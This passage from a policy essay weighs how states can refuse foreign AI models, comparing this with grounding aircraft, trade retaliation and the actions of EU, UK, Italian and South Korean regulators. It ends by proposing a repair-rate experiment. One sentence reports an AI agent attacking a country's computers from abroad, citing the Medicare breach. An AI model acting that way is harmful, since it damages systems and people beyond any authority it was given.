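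A decision against a foreign AI model could provoke trade retaliation. Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Tariffs imposed over a fine on an AI company might hurt carmakers or winemakers, who would then lobby against the fine. A government can make retaliation harder to justify by publishing its criteria in advance and applying them to American, Chinese and domestic models. It can also act together with other countries, as aviation regulators did when they grounded the 737 MAX within three days of one another.

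### Why an aircraft is easier to refuse

A ban on a remotely served model is harder to enforce than a ban on an aircraft. If an aviation authority distrusts a design, it can withhold a certificate, and the jet can't legally carry passengers. Airports, insurers and air traffic controllers all see the aircraft, and only a few companies operate airliners. A remotely served model has no such checkpoint. Thousands of firms may have built it into their products, and a person using a VPN can reach it from a country where it is banned. South Korea's action against DeepSeek removed the app from app stores but left the website open.

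Refusing an aircraft also removes most of the danger, because the aircraft can't fly in the country, but refusing a model removes only the danger from its approved use. An agent in a foreign data centre can still attack the country's computers, as the Medicare breach showed.

Boeing also had money tied up in hundreds of finished jets that it couldn't deliver until regulators were satisfied. An AI developer that loses a small market can sell the same computing power to someone else the next day. The developer or its government can also cut off a hosted model at once, which Boeing can't do with a jet it has sold, so the importing state may be threatening to refuse something that the other side could take away.

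In one respect, an AI model is easier to refuse than an aircraft. An airline can't replace 30 grounded jets in a week, but a hospital that has planned ahead can often switch models in days. Governments could strengthen their position considerably by requiring critical services to keep a tested substitute ready. Refusing a model would then be less disruptive, which would make the threat to refuse it more believable. The substitute would help just as much if a foreign government cut off access to the first model.

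### Market, law or alliance

The record so far is short and mixed.

| Authority | What it can do to a foreign developer | What it has obtained |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Demand information and access, ask for a withdrawal, fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Replies about the summer's incidents |
| UK's AISI | Persuade | Repairs to several models before release |
| Italy | Enforce data-protection and consumer law | An order on personal data; clearer warnings from DeepSeek |
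| South Korea | Suspend an app; fine up to about $20,000 under its AI law | A revised privacy policy from DeepSeek |

Alliances have produced the most useful safety repairs, because they gave British testers access to models before release. But an alliance is also the easiest advantage to lose, and it didn't bring Australia a prompt warning. Laws last longer and can make developers disclose information they would rather keep private. But a law gives a developer little reason to make an expensive change unless the country has a valuable market and its officials have the power to close it.

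Market size probably matters most when a repair is costly, provided a law turns it into a specific threat. For cheap repairs, good testers with a friendly contact at the company may get faster results. None of these gives an importing state much influence over a home government that has decided to withhold a model from other countries. Small states can't create a large market, but they can agree in advance to all restrict a model if one of them finds a serious, confirmed fault, and to keep the restrictions until the developer fixes it.

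The EU's cases will provide some evidence. If OpenAI or Anthropic changes how it contains models under test and the Commission makes the change binding, the law will have protected people well beyond Europe. If the companies win on the research exemption, or Washington's threats lead the Commission to drop the cases, the AI Act will look much weaker. But a single case can't show whether the law or the market caused a change, and the companies may already have been planning it.

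An experiment could better separate the effect of good evidence from that of power. Testers from several countries would look for faults in the same models and pool what they found. They would report every fault to the developer immediately, with the sender chosen at random from the EU's AI Office, AISI and a small country's institute. After 60 days, they would count how many of the faults reported by each sender the developer had fixed. With about 55 comparable faults per sender, they could tell a repair rate of 50 percent from one of 75 percent. If the developer acted on the small country's reports as often as on the AI Office's, good evidence would matter more than power, and small states could put less effort into gaining leverage and more into finding faults.
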